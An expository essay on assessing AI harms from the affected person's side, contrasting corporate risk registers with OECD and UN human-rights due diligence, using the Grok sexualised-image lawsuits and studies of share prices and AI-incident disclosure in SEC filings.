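# Assessing AI harms from the affected person's side

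## Harm to people and loss to the company: two meanings of risk

AI risk assessment means finding out what could go wrong with an AI system, how badly, and what to do about it. Companies draw on two traditions for this, which use the word "risk" differently. Enterprise risk management starts from the company and is used to find whatever could keep it from reaching its goals. "Risk" here usually means corporate risk, a possible loss to the company itself. Human rights due diligence starts from the people whom the company's activities could hurt. It is based on texts written for business by the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. In this tradition, "risk" means harm to affected persons, a term that covers anyone whose rights, health, safety or livelihood an AI system may damage, whether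 or not they use it.

Suppose a woman posts an ordinary photograph of herself on a social network. A stranger uses an image generator to make a nude version of it and posts that under her picture, and other people copy it. She has never used the generator, has no account with its developer and has accepted no terms of service.

This woman is invented, but her situation resembles several real ones. Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026) describes how the social network X built in the image editor from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, so a stranger could sexualise someone's photo and circulate it on the same platform. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises one resulting complaint, filed on 18 November 2026 and so far unproven. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges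 that users asked Grok for explicit images under a photo of her in a hijab, and that Grok posted them, in one version with the hijab removed. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato is also suing xAI. According to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026), she wants the company to delete the images of her and stop Grok from making more.

### The case in a risk register

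A risk register is a company's internal list of risks, often a spreadsheet with one row for each. A row typically holds a description, scores for likelihood and impact, the manager responsible for the risk, and the countermeasures. Many companies multiply the two scores and rank the risks by the result.

The developer's risk register might list the woman's case under "misuse of image editing for non-consensual sexual content". Suppose the risk team rates the likelihood at 4 out of 5, and the impact at 3 out of 5 because it expects some lawsuits and perhaps a fine. Multiplying the two, which is an ordinary way to score risk, gives 12. A prompt filter then lowers the likelihood to 2 and the score to 6, so the entry moves down the list. The impact rating measures the company's loss from the images. If the women depicted could not afford lawyers and lived where no regulator would act, the team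 could reasonably rate the impact at 1, even though the images and their audience would be the same.

| | In the developer's risk register | From her side |
|---|---|---|
| The event | A user misuses the product | A stranger publishes a sexual image of her |
| Its size | Expected fines, damages and lost advertisers | What the image does to her life, how many people see it, whether anyone can recall the copies |
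| A countermeasure works if | Fewer people sue, or an insurer pays | Fewer such images exist |
| The matter ends when | The company wins or settles | The last copy is gone, if that ever happens |

One detail of Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint closely fits the third row. She says that after she reported the images, they stayed up for a time, hidden from her but visible to everyone else. Hiding images only from the person who reported them could reduce complaints without reducing the harm.

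Companies rarely publish their risk registers, but the risk factors they disclose to investors suggest how the entries are worded. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, warned in its 2026 stock market filing that Grok's "Spicy" mode presents "heightened risks, including reputational harm", and later in the same sentence mentioned "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" (MLex, 2026). According to Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now*, SpaceX said these risks could lead to regulatory scrutiny, lawsuits and advertiser backlash. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) adds the loss of access to certain markets, which SpaceX said had already happened. By August the company had set aside $354 million for probable litigation losses (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026).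 That sum doesn't show what the images alone may cost, because SpaceX's legal proceedings also include privacy and patent disputes, as Swift (2026) reports in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*. A prospectus is meant to tell investors what they could lose, so its focus on the company's losses is not evidence that xAI's staff were indifferent to the women.

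### Whose objectives?

Many registers follow ISO 31000, the risk management guideline of the International Organization for Standardization, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. What counts as a risk therefore depends on whose objectives are used. If the developer's board has adopted the objective that nobody makes sexual images of real people with its product, every such image is a failure, and the risk team has to score it whether or not anyone sues. If the objectives are revenue, growth and good relations with regulators, an image matters only if it affects them. ISO 31000 permits either reading, but the second fits it better because it is a standard for organisations. In the wording that the OECD cites, risk management is a set of activities "to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk".

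An effect in this sense can also be good. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise includes opportunities as well as threats in its AI risk framework. A permissive image mode may attract subscribers, and a manager can weigh that gain against the expected fines, but the woman in the photograph gains nothing. NIST also notes that a company can respond to a risk by mitigating, avoiding, transferring or accepting it. Transferring the risk, for instance through insurance, protects the developer without removing any images, and when the developer accepts the risk, the woman bears it.

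### The UN and OECD texts

The due diligence texts define whose interests count. The two main instruments are the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD Guidelines date from 1976, and governments last amended them in 2023. John Ruggie, a political scientist and special representative of the UN Secretary-General, drafted the UN Guiding Principles, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They set out states' duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies' responsibility to respect human rights, and the need for access to remedy. The OECD revised its Guidelines in 2011 to match.

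Neither text legally binds companies. The Human Rights Council's endorsement of the Guiding Principles does not make them law for private firms, and the Principles create no new obligations under international law. The OECD Guidelines are recommendations from governments to companies. The governments commit to promoting them, and each runs a National Contact Point, an office that takes complaints against companies and can offer mediation but cannot order anyone to pay. The OECD treats its recommendations as separate from legal liability, but notes that legislators increasingly write the same expectations into law. The example that courts have tested most is France's 2017 duty-of-vigilance law, which requires large companies to publish a plan for preventing harm to people and the environment.

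In the OECD Guidelines, risk means the likelihood of adverse impacts on people, the environment and society, which the OECD calls an "outward-facing" approach. "Adverse impact" is the due diligence term for harm, and the harm counts whether or not the company suffers a loss. The EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to public interests and fundamental rights, so the outward-facing meaning is not limited to human rights specialists.

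On 19 February 2026 the OECD (2026) applied this approach to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Ministers had asked for practical advice on carrying out the organisation's AI Principles when they revised them in May 2024. An expert group of more than 100 people from governments, companies, unions and civil society did the preparatory work, and two OECD committees approved the text on 26 January 2026. According to the OECD, all its members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance. It is voluntary, like the Guidelines it builds on, and the OECD warns companies not to treat it as a blueprint for legal compliance. It covers suppliers of data, computing power and money; companies that develop and operate AI systems; and businesses that use them.

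The OECD made its due diligence guidance for responsible AI "risk-agnostic", with no fixed list of AI harms, so that it would not become outdated. In *Risk-agnostic approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD objects that the guidance therefore gives companies no concrete actions for the dangers workers face. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch calls the omission a serious gap but still finds the risk-based framing useful.

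A smaller problem is the OECD glossary's loose definition of "assessment". The OECD notes that in other frameworks the word may refer to a company's involvement in harm or to risks to the company itself, and it accepts all of these senses for its own use. A company could therefore assess its exposure to lawsuits and describe the result in the OECD's terms. The same glossary defines risk in terms of harm to others, which better reflects what the OECD intends, but the loose wording of "assessment" invites the confusion that this definition should prevent.

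### The six steps of due diligence

The OECD divides due diligence into six steps, which a company carries out at the same time and repeats for as long as it operates. The developer of the image generator would apply them roughly as follows.

1. Embed responsible conduct in policies and management. The board takes on oversight, named managers take on the work, and the company sets up a way of recording incidents. The OECD suggests tying staff evaluations to these policies, which would matter for a team whose targets otherwise reward growth in image generation.
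2. Identify and assess actual and potential harm. The developer first scans widely, covering foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, and draws on complaints, incident databases, court cases and conversations with the people at risk. It then examines the worst areas closely, works out its own involvement, and ranks the harms by severity and likelihood. The OECD's own example of a grave harm is an AI system that someone uses to make explicit images of a person for harassment and blackmail.
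3. Cease, prevent and mitigate. The developer can filter prompts and outputs, limit how many images a user may make, or withdraw the feature. Where severe harm is already occurring, the OECD advises halting deployment until the company can manage the risk.
4. Track the results. The figure to watch is how many new images of this kind still appear. The number of complaints is a poor substitute.
5. Communicate what the company has done about the harm.
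6. Provide for remedy, or cooperate in it. For the woman this might begin with deletion of the images and go on to compensation.

A conventional risk process has counterparts to most of these steps. According to the OECD, the gaps in other AI frameworks are mainly in stakeholder engagement (two-way consultation with affected people before a company decides) and remedy. These are the steps in which the woman would have a say or receive something.

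### Causing, contributing, being directly linked

A company's due diligence responsibilities depend on how the company is involved in a harm. The OECD distinguishes three forms of involvement and gives an AI scenario for each.

A company causes a harm when its own activities bring it about. In the OECD's scenario, a developer trains a generative model partly on its subscribers' private data without properly telling them, and fails to stop the model from leaking that data in its outputs. Such a company must stop the harm, prevent further harm and remedy the harm already done.

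A company contributes to harm when its activities cause harm in combination with those of others, or when it causes, helps or encourages someone else to do harm. Trivial contributions do not count. The OECD gives the example of a firm that sells software for monitoring workers through cameras, emails and internal messages. The software can flag employees who speak negatively about their employer. The firm sells it to a company with a reported record of unlawful union-busting, which uses the results to dismiss people it suspects of organising a union. In the OECD's analysis, the vendor has contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to do harm, the design lacked safeguards, and the customer's record was a warning. The OECD expects the vendor to end its contribution, remedy its share of the harm, and use its leverage (any influence it has over the customer) to reduce the remaining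 risk.

In the OECD's variation on this example, a university obtains the same software for a study of productivity and secretly monitors its own staff with it. Here the vendor has not substantially facilitated the harm, because neither the customer nor the stated purpose gave cause for alarm. So whether a vendor has substantially facilitated a harm can depend on what it could foresee, even when the product is the same.

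The weakest form of involvement is direct linkage, in which a business partner does the harm and the company is connected to it through its products, services or operations. For example, a developer of a skin cancer detector buys images from a firm whose workers label thousands of them, many graphic, without psychological support. Many of the workers report damage to their mental health. The developer has neither caused nor contributed to this harm, but it is still expected to press its supplier to change. It is not expected to provide the remedy itself. If it keeps buying the images and does nothing, its linkage may turn into contribution over time.

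None of the OECD's scenarios has a private individual as the wrongdoer, so placing the image generator among them takes some inference. The more natural reading is that the developer contributed to the harm, since the stranger chose the victim and asked for the image. This holds at least where the developer offers a mode for sexual content, has weak filters, and knows that people have abused similar tools. A photo editor with strong safeguards that one determined user defeats looks more like the university case. One could also argue that the image generator's developer caused the harm, because the leaky model in the first scenario also produces its output in response to users, and the OECD still places that harm with the developer. Causing and contributing both bring a responsibility for remedy, however, so the choice between them matters less than whether the developer contributed at all.

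xAI's own litigation bears on that dispute. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that the company sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. He may well be liable. That would not clear the developer under the OECD's test, though, since contribution ordinarily presupposes that somebody else did wrong as well.

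### The third parties of AI

The woman is a third party, meaning an affected person who is not the developer, its customer, or a user of the system. Some affected people are users instead, such as a subscriber whose private data a chatbot leaks or someone a chatbot encourages to self-harm. A person who has had no dealings with the developer, but whose data it scraped from a public website, is also a third party.

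AI systems can harm the people they score as well as the people they depict. The OECD's examples include defendants whose sentences depend on an AI system and thousands of families who lose financial aid after biased recommendations in a welfare service. The OECD's *Responsible business conduct and technology* adds job applicants who face discriminatory hiring software. In each case, a court, an agency or an employer chooses the system, not the person being judged. The same is true of the workers in the surveillance scenario, whose employer is the customer.

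Other third parties lose their work to automation, which is why the OECD urges companies to build systems that supplement human labour. Others are the targets of an attack, such as a group whose movements someone tracks with AI in order to act against it. Some people are harmed before a system has any users. The OECD points out that people who label and moderate training data can face low wages, long hours and distress from what they have to look at. Many of them work for a contractor rather than the developer.

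Third parties have little commercial leverage over the developer. A dissatisfied customer can cancel a subscription, and the developer sees the loss in its sales figures, but the woman in the photograph has no subscription to cancel. Public enforcement does not necessarily start with the harm to her either. According to Popular AI, the lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon filed in November 2026 over Grok's images chiefly allege that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. Oregon also challenges the safeguards themselves as inadequate, and a court order to improve them would help her too. Unless the developer looks for people like her, it will probably first hear of her through a report form, a journalist or a lawyer's letter.

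## How harm to people is turned into corporate risk

When the woman in the photograph complains, the developer has two problems. Sexual images of her are circulating, and she may sue, go to a regulator or talk to a journalist. The developer can deal with the second problem while the images continue to circulate.

In *Human Rights Due Diligence as Risk Management* (2016), Björn Fasterling, a law professor at EDHEC Business School, contrasts harm to people with "social risk", a form of corporate risk he defines as the power that people with a poor opinion of a company have over its value. He argues that managing social risk is incompatible with managing harm to people, because the two differ at every step: what the company looks for, how it measures what it finds, what counts as reducing it, and which trade-offs are acceptable. The argument is conceptual. Fasterling did not count how many companies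 get this wrong, and he grants that their risk processes vary widely.

### Where the two processes part

A company looking for harm to people asks whose rights its activities could damage, while a company looking for corporate risk asks who could damage the company. In a 2005 paper that Fasterling cites, Beth Kytle and John Ruggie, who later drafted the UN Guiding Principles, described such risk as pressure from an "empowered stakeholder" over a social issue. That description leaves out people without power, however badly the company treats them. Looking for corporate risk also picks up events that harm nobody's rights. A blocked road delays a mine just as long whether or not the protesters have a just grievance, so a manager who only wants to avoid delays has no need to find out whether they do.

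Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies assess harm by how severe it is for the people affected. But enterprise risk management needs a common unit, usually money, to compare risks as different as a lawsuit and a late delivery. To convert harm into money, a company would need data on what abuses have cost other companies. Fasterling notes that large datasets of this kind were missing when he wrote, because someone has to judge case by case whether a company's conduct was an abuse.

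The two processes also differ in what counts as reducing a risk. A company that follows the 2009 edition of ISO 31000 may avoid, mitigate, transfer or accept a risk, or even increase it to pursue an opportunity. Only some of these responses help the people at risk. A charitable programme might calm critics, for example, but according to the official commentary on the UN Guiding Principles, good works do not offset a failure to respect human rights.

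Fasterling mentions a mining case, reported by Catherine Coumans, in which efforts to lower corporate risk may have made things worse for people. The company worked with consultants, development agencies and socially responsible investment firms, whose involvement may have helped harmful practices continue. Coumans argues that such outsiders can lend a company legitimacy while confidentiality agreements keep them silent about the abuses they see.

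The last difference is whether a gain can offset a harm. In corporate risk management, a large enough profit can justify a possible fine, and prevention is worth paying for only up to the loss it avoids. Fasterling cites the business ethicist Denis Arnold, who instead treats respect for human rights as an absolute limit on how a company may do business. On that view, a company cannot make up for a harm with a gain somewhere else.

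Fasterling's examples include a tunnel builder and an employer that discriminates. With some invented details, they show how corporate risk can fall further than the harm to people does. Suppose the tunnel could run under either of two neighbourhoods and would endanger the same number of homes in each, but only the residents of the first have lawyers and know the mayor. Moving the tunnel to the second neighbourhood lowers the builder's corporate risk and endangers just as many homes. Suppose also that the employer turns away applicants from a minority in all twenty countries where it operates. If it stops only in the five where this is illegal, it may have dealt with most of its corporate risk, but applicants in the other fifteen are no better off.

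X set a similar limit on Grok in January 2026 after a global backlash over sexualised images, including bans and warnings by some governments, as Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. According to a company statement that DW quotes, X stopped all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing through the Grok account. It also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". If the editing block works, it protects people everywhere. The block on generating images leaves a gap, because geoblocks normally depend on the user's location. Someone in a country without a ban could still make an image of a woman in a country that has one.

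### The expected loss

Fasterling also describes a paradox: a company that is skilled at managing reactions may take on projects that are more dangerous to people. A simple formula shows how this can happen. The company's expected loss from a harm is

L = p × t × a × K

where

- p is the chance that the harm occurs;
- t is the chance that someone then traces it to the company;
- a is the chance that somebody who can impose a cost, such as a court, a regulator or a large customer, then acts;
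- K is the cost they impose.

The table applies the formula to two entries in the image generator's risk register. All the numbers are invented.

| | Sexual images of non-users | Outage for paying clients |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| t | 0.2 | 1 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| K | €10 million | €2 million |
| L | €100,000 | €800,000 |

The images have a low t because copies on other sites rarely show which generator made them, and a low a because few of the women can afford to sue. Clients affected by the outage know at once whose service failed, and their contracts probably entitle them to compensation. The outage therefore scores eight times as high as the images, even though a successful claim over the images would cost the company five times as much.

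The formula has no term for what the images do to the women. Only p affects both the loss and the harm. The developer might halve a by meeting its critics, funding a charity and settling early with anyone who threatens to sue. L would then fall to €50,000, but the number of images would stay the same.

A manager who wants to lower L will look for the cheapest factor to change. Suppose a better filter would halve p and cost €60,000, while a campaign to win over critics would halve a and cost €20,000. Either one alone would save €50,000, so only the campaign is worth its price. Once the campaign has worked, halving p would save only €25,000, which gives the manager even less reason to pay for prevention.

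The paradox follows if the company also has a fixed limit on the losses it will accept. Suppose the board tolerates an expected loss of €100,000 from this feature. With a at 0.05, the developer could launch a more permissive mode that makes the harm certain and stay within that limit, since 1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × €10 million is €100,000. The register would show the same figure as before, although the chance of harm would have doubled.

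If nobody will ever act, a is zero and prevention saves the company nothing. Mares raises this problem in *Securing human rights through risk-management methods*, which studies the UN Guiding Principles and standards from the World Bank and its private-sector arm. He warns that without the threat of liability, prevention may become "flexible and optional". He adds that outside observers are poorly placed to notice, because companies have several ways to make their human rights record look better than it is.

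Being caught does not always change a company's behaviour, since the harm may earn more than it costs. Horwitz and Tham, reporting for Reuters on internal documents about scam advertisements at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, found that the company regarded fines as certain and expected them to reach up to $1 billion. It was earning $3.5 billion every six months from ads that carried higher legal risk. Fortune (2025) adds that Meta was willing to give up no more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million, to act against suspicious ads. Meta's staff also reportedly judged that these ads would almost certainly bring in more than a settlement with regulators would cost.

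That comparison leaves out the people who lost money to the scams. Horwitz and Tham also report that Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scam ads. *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* reports that company spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. The fall could well mean that there were fewer scams, but it could also mean that fewer people bothered to report them.

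### The case for convergence

The formula treats t, a and K as independent of how grave the harm is. Many supporters of due diligence would dispute that, because grave harms are harder to hide, move journalists, courts and governments to act, and lead to higher costs. On this view, a company protecting its own long-term interests would prevent the worst harms anyway. TeachBHR's *Human Rights Due Diligence*, a teaching resource, quotes a UN guide that distinguishes risks to human rights from risks to the enterprise but adds that "the former increasingly leads to the latter".

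In Governance Intelligence's *What are adverse human rights impacts costing your company?*, Ruggie recalls meeting many companies during his UN mandate, from 2005 to 2011, that had borne significant legal, reputational and operational costs because of concerns about their human rights impacts. He recommends making human rights part of a firm's overall risk management. This helps because a risk department typically already has a budget and the board's attention, while a new human rights team may have neither.

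The UN Guiding Principles allow this arrangement on one condition. The official commentary on Principle 17, which Fasterling quotes, lets a company include human rights due diligence in its enterprise risk management, provided that the process goes "beyond simply identifying and managing material risks to the company itself" and covers risks to rights-holders, the people whose rights are at stake. A company may therefore use a single register, but not one that lists harm to people only where L is large, because that would leave out the rights-holders the condition is meant to protect.

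Fasterling thinks integration can work, but only if respect for human rights becomes a corporate goal that shapes strategy. Otherwise, the risk team will keep measuring everything against the company's existing goals. The question mattered in practice when he wrote, because most of the companies that had described their approach in a survey by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said they would integrate human rights into their risk frameworks.

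Scholars also disagree about Ruggie's motives. The philosopher Florian Wettstein read him as mainly making a business case. Rogge (2022), in *Risk, Uncertainty and the Future of Corporate Human Rights Due Diligence*, replies that Ruggie quietly put people first, because his method gives risk to people priority over risk to business. Rogge compares advocates of due diligence to tightrope walkers because they balance ethical and economic arguments, leaning towards one or the other as the audience requires. He accepts the economic arguments but wants policymakers to put the ethical ones first.

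Where L is small, the business case for due diligence fails. The company then still has a duty to do it only if it owes this to people anyway, with the business case as an extra argument.

Near the start of its 2026 guidance on AI, the OECD says that companies with a reputation for responsible practices find it easier to raise capital, attract business partners and deal with regulators. Preventing harm early can also open foreign markets and spare a company the cost of rebuilding its systems for each region's rules. Business customers increasingly ask about AI risk management before they buy. The OECD concludes that ethics and commercial success reinforce each other in a "virtuous cycle".

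Some of the OECD's commercial arguments are clearly right. SpaceX has told investors that it already lost access to certain markets over Grok's images. But customers mostly ask about their own worries, and a company buying image software may care more about outages and leaked data than about what happens to strangers' photographs. The commercial arguments give a developer no reason to prevent a harm that investors, customers and regulators would all ignore, although the OECD still expects the developer to prevent it under its six steps.

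### What abuses have cost companies

There is more evidence on the business case now than when Fasterling wrote, though the main studies do not concern AI. Most of this evidence comes from share prices. Researchers estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved, given the market as a whole, and attribute any difference from the actual movement to the bad news.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examines how share prices responded to penalties announced by British financial regulators from January 2001 to January 2011. Unusually, the regulators announced a case only after they had finished investigating and set the penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and the fine on the same day. On average, a firm's market value fell by about nine times the fine. Firms lost value only when the misconduct hurt customers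 or investors. When the victims were third parties, such as people harmed by money laundering, the announcement had no effect on share prices.

The likely explanation is that customers expect worse treatment themselves when they learn that a firm cheats its customers, but they learn little from harm to strangers about how the firm will treat them. So K can be several times the fine for a wronged customer, but may be only the fine for the woman in the photograph. In a column for VoxEU, the three researchers conclude that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs against third parties.

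*Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) covers a much wider range of harms, using 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance misconduct at 2,309 US-listed companies from 2007 to 2020. Over the seven trading days around the news, shares fell by an average of 0.12 per cent more than expected, or about $90 million for a company of average size in the sample. The fall was 0.20 per cent for financially material incidents, meaning those likely to affect the company's results, and 0.07 per cent for the rest.

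Publicity mattered a great deal, and news in the least influential sources produced no significant loss. Severity, as rated by the data provider RepRisk, had a less consistent effect. Over three days, shares fell by 0.13 per cent after more severe incidents and 0.05 per cent after milder ones, but over seven days they fell by 0.11 and 0.13 per cent respectively. When more severe incidents appeared in more influential media, the seven-day fall reached 0.22 per cent. The group averages imply that shares fell by roughly 0.08 per cent over three days, and almost not at all over seven, after the 8,667 more severe incidents in the least influential sources. This estimate is calculated from rounded averages and has not been tested, but it fits the formula better than it fits the convergence view. Harms that never reached the news are missing from the data, and they presumably cost the companies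 even less.

The best evidence for convergence comes from mining. *The Value of Names*, by Kreitmeir, Lane and Raschky, examines mining companies that news reports linked to the killing of activists, using data on 354 such attacks in 31 countries between 1998 and 2019. According to the June 2026 summary by Kreitmeir and colleagues, the companies' shares fell by an average of 2 percentage points more than expected over ten days, and the median company lost between $100 million and $150 million in value. No company in the sample was convicted or fined, and the victims were neither customers nor suppliers. Harm to third parties can therefore be expensive for a company even without a court case, which one would not expect from Armour and colleagues' results.

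Some of that cost seems to come from customers buying less. New contracts with customers in countries with strong civil liberties fell by 19 to 21 per cent. An October 2025 version of the paper had put the drop at 32 per cent, using a different group of countries. Customers in authoritarian countries did not cut back, and may have bought more.

Still, the losses depended on whether reports named the company and how much attention the killing received. Mining companies that operated near a killing but were not named suffered no significant loss. Named companies also suffered no significant loss when the killing fell on a day crowded with other news, though the deaths were just as grave. Kreitmeir and colleagues stress that a report naming a company does not prove it had any part in the killing. Some companies may therefore have suffered losses over violence they did not commission.

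The killings have continued despite these losses. Kreitmeir and colleagues found that companies paying a larger share of a country's mining royalties were more likely to be linked to a killing. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that local interests in mining revenue help to sustain the violence. If paramilitaries or others outside the company carry out the killings, a fall in its share price may do little to stop them.

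## Which harms developers' filings and safety frameworks record

Company documents give more direct evidence than share prices of which harms companies treat as their own problem. Listed companies must tell investors what could go wrong with their AI, and some developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers they test a model for before release. Researchers have compared the warnings to investors with the harms that AI systems later caused.

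### Financial and impact materiality

Companies listed in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's securities regulator. Each company must disclose its material risks in a section on risk factors and may be liable for misstating them. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably find it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. This test, called financial materiality, covers harm to people only where it is also a risk to the company. Under a second test, impact materiality, a company must disclose a harm that is significant for people even if it costs the company nothing. The EU's sustainability reporting standards use both tests, although none of their ten topics is specifically about AI.

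Financial materiality also depends on the company's size, because investors weigh a risk against the whole company. An accident that costs €10 million could alarm the shareholders of a small robot maker, while a company with yearly profits of €50 billion could reasonably leave it out of its filings, even if the injuries were identical.

Defenders of financial materiality see no need for a second test because they expect harm to outsiders to become costly for the company and therefore to appear in its filings anyway. This version of the convergence argument can be checked against records, and in *Whose Risks Count?* Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did so for AI. The answer matters to them because disclosure can change what companies do. Earlier research they cite found that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings.

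### 1,901 incidents and the filings around them

Allmendinger and colleagues gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases of harm involving AI, covering January 2016 to early September 2026. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had supplied or used the systems involved. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted both sets by the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 74 earlier lists of AI risks. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, repeated parts of the coding. A human coder checked 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. Agreement with Opus was 0.92 and 0.89 respectively, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

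The comparison needs a filing from before the incident and another from after it, and 1,901 incidents had both. For each one, the researchers checked whether the company had named that type of risk in the filings in force at the time of the incident. They then checked whether the company named it in its next annual or quarterly report, or reported the incident in a separate notice.

Two incidents from November 2024, both involving Google's parent company Alphabet, show how this works. In one, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet's annual report from January 2024 had listed "harmful content" among its AI risks, and the next one did too, so the incident counts as disclosed. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, which threatened their income and press freedom. Alphabet named no risk of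 this type before or afterwards.

In half of the incidents (950 of 1,901), the company did not name the type of harm either before or after the incident. It named the type both before and after in 845 incidents, only after in 99, and only before in 7.

Companies disclosed the type of 67 per cent of system failures, which include false information, unreliable performance and security holes, but only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, which cover damage to shared sources of information, democratic processes and the distribution of power. None of the 65 incidents that damaged the information ecosystem, as the Turkish one did, had a matching disclosure. The pattern was similar when the researchers grouped incidents by who suffered. Companies had not disclosed the type of harm in 41 per cent of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53 per cent of those that harmed groups, and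 78 per cent of those that harmed society.

Allmendinger and colleagues think the reason is that harms to society give no individual a claim. A person who suffers discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, sue or stop using the service. When search results get worse for a whole country, hardly anyone can do the same. That would fit the loss formula, in which a harm that nobody can act on costs the company nothing. However, the researchers observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them, so some of the undisclosed harms may have been expensive.

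### Could the gap be an artefact?

The gap might exist because harms to society happened mostly at companies, or in years, with short lists of AI risks, rather than because of the kind of harm. To test this, the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year and matched the incidents to the filings again, repeating the process 1,000 times. After a shuffle, an incident that had harmed society might be labelled "privacy" or "false information", so its chance of a match depended only on how much that company was disclosing at the time.

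Companies had warned in advance of 62 per cent of system failures but only 1 per cent of harms to society. With shuffled labels, the figures would have been 54 and 29 per cent. So the companies whose AI harmed society did disclose other AI risks, but almost never the relevant ones. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet had warned of 66 per cent of its system failures and Microsoft of 60 per cent, but neither had warned of any of its harms to society. Meta's figures were 61 and 4 per cent.

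The result depends more on how finely one sorts the harms. The MIT repository groups its 24 types into seven domains. If a company gets credit for naming any risk in the same domain, the undisclosed share of harms to society falls from 98 to 58 per cent, while that of system failures stays at 33 per cent. If any mention of harm from AI is enough, the shares fall to 33 and 20 per cent. Allmendinger and colleagues defend the finer sorting, arguing that a warning about inaccurate chatbots should not count as one about damage to the information ecosystem.

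That seems right, though the distinction is not always clear. Alphabet's current annual report when the Turkish outlets lost their readers also said that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society". A generous reader could count this as disclosure, but it is a very thin warning, and Alphabet went on to describe the consequences as lawsuits, reputational damage and regulatory scrutiny for itself.

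### More disclosure since ChatGPT

The share of incidents whose type the company never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, though the improvement is uneven.

| Kind of harm | Type undisclosed, earlier | Type undisclosed, recently |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination or toxic content affecting groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
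| Harms to society at large | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

The number of undisclosed incidents stayed at roughly 25 to 35 per quarter, while disclosed incidents rose from an average of about 20 per quarter in 2021 to about 70 by early 2026, so the undisclosed share fell. Companies deserve some credit for the lower share, because many of the newer incidents would have counted as undisclosed if companies had kept their old lists of risks.

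Companies' own incidents did not usually prompt them to disclose new types of AI risk in their filings. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases of a company first disclosing a type of AI risk, and only 6 per cent came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. When a company had an incident of a type it had not disclosed, its next filing included that type only 9 per cent of the time. Of the 972 first disclosures, 94 per cent came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, so companies seem to have been responding to public discussion of AI.

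A company can score highly in this study by listing broad types of harm. One sentence in Alphabet's annual report lists harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, intellectual property infringement, defamation, data privacy and cybersecurity. Every later incident of a matching type then counts as disclosed, even if the sentence gives little information about it. In a check of 94 disclosed incidents, both coders found that the matching passage described the right kind of harm in 89. But Opus judged 43 of the matches to be general, meaning that they described the harm only for the company's AI as a whole or for a different system. Companies therefore disclosed at most half of the incidents.

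Another reason for caution is that companies' lists of AI risks may be becoming less informative, as their cybersecurity warnings did. Research found that companies that warned investors about cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer breaches later. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include such warnings whatever their actual exposure, and the link weakened.

### Whose harm the filings describe

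A company can also disclose a type of risk without describing harm to people. Microsoft warned in 2018 that its AI algorithms might be flawed and its datasets biased, "subjecting us to competitive harm, legal liability, and brand or reputational harm". Under the SEC study's terms, that warning covers a finding from the same year that Microsoft's face analysis software rated black men's expressions as more negative than white men's, although the warning doesn't mention the men.

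Of the 951 incidents whose type a company disclosed at some point, 365 had matching passages that named only the company as harmed. Most of these were in the domain of AI safety and system failures (245 of 383 incidents). The share was higher for harms that arise from how people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much (35 of 38), and much lower across the other five domains combined (85 of 530). So filings often mention customers, users or the public, especially where the danger is discrimination, misuse or a loss of privacy, but much less often where a system breaks down or people trust it too much.

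Tesla is a partial exception. It has told investors that its vehicles "have been involved" in accidents and that it expects more accidents "resulting in death or personal injury". For 93 per cent of its incidents, it had warned of that type of incident in advance. A crash involving a driver-assistance system endangers people in the car and on the road, and it is also a financial risk to investors because such systems are central to Tesla's business. The interests of investors and affected people converge here, so the filings record the harm.

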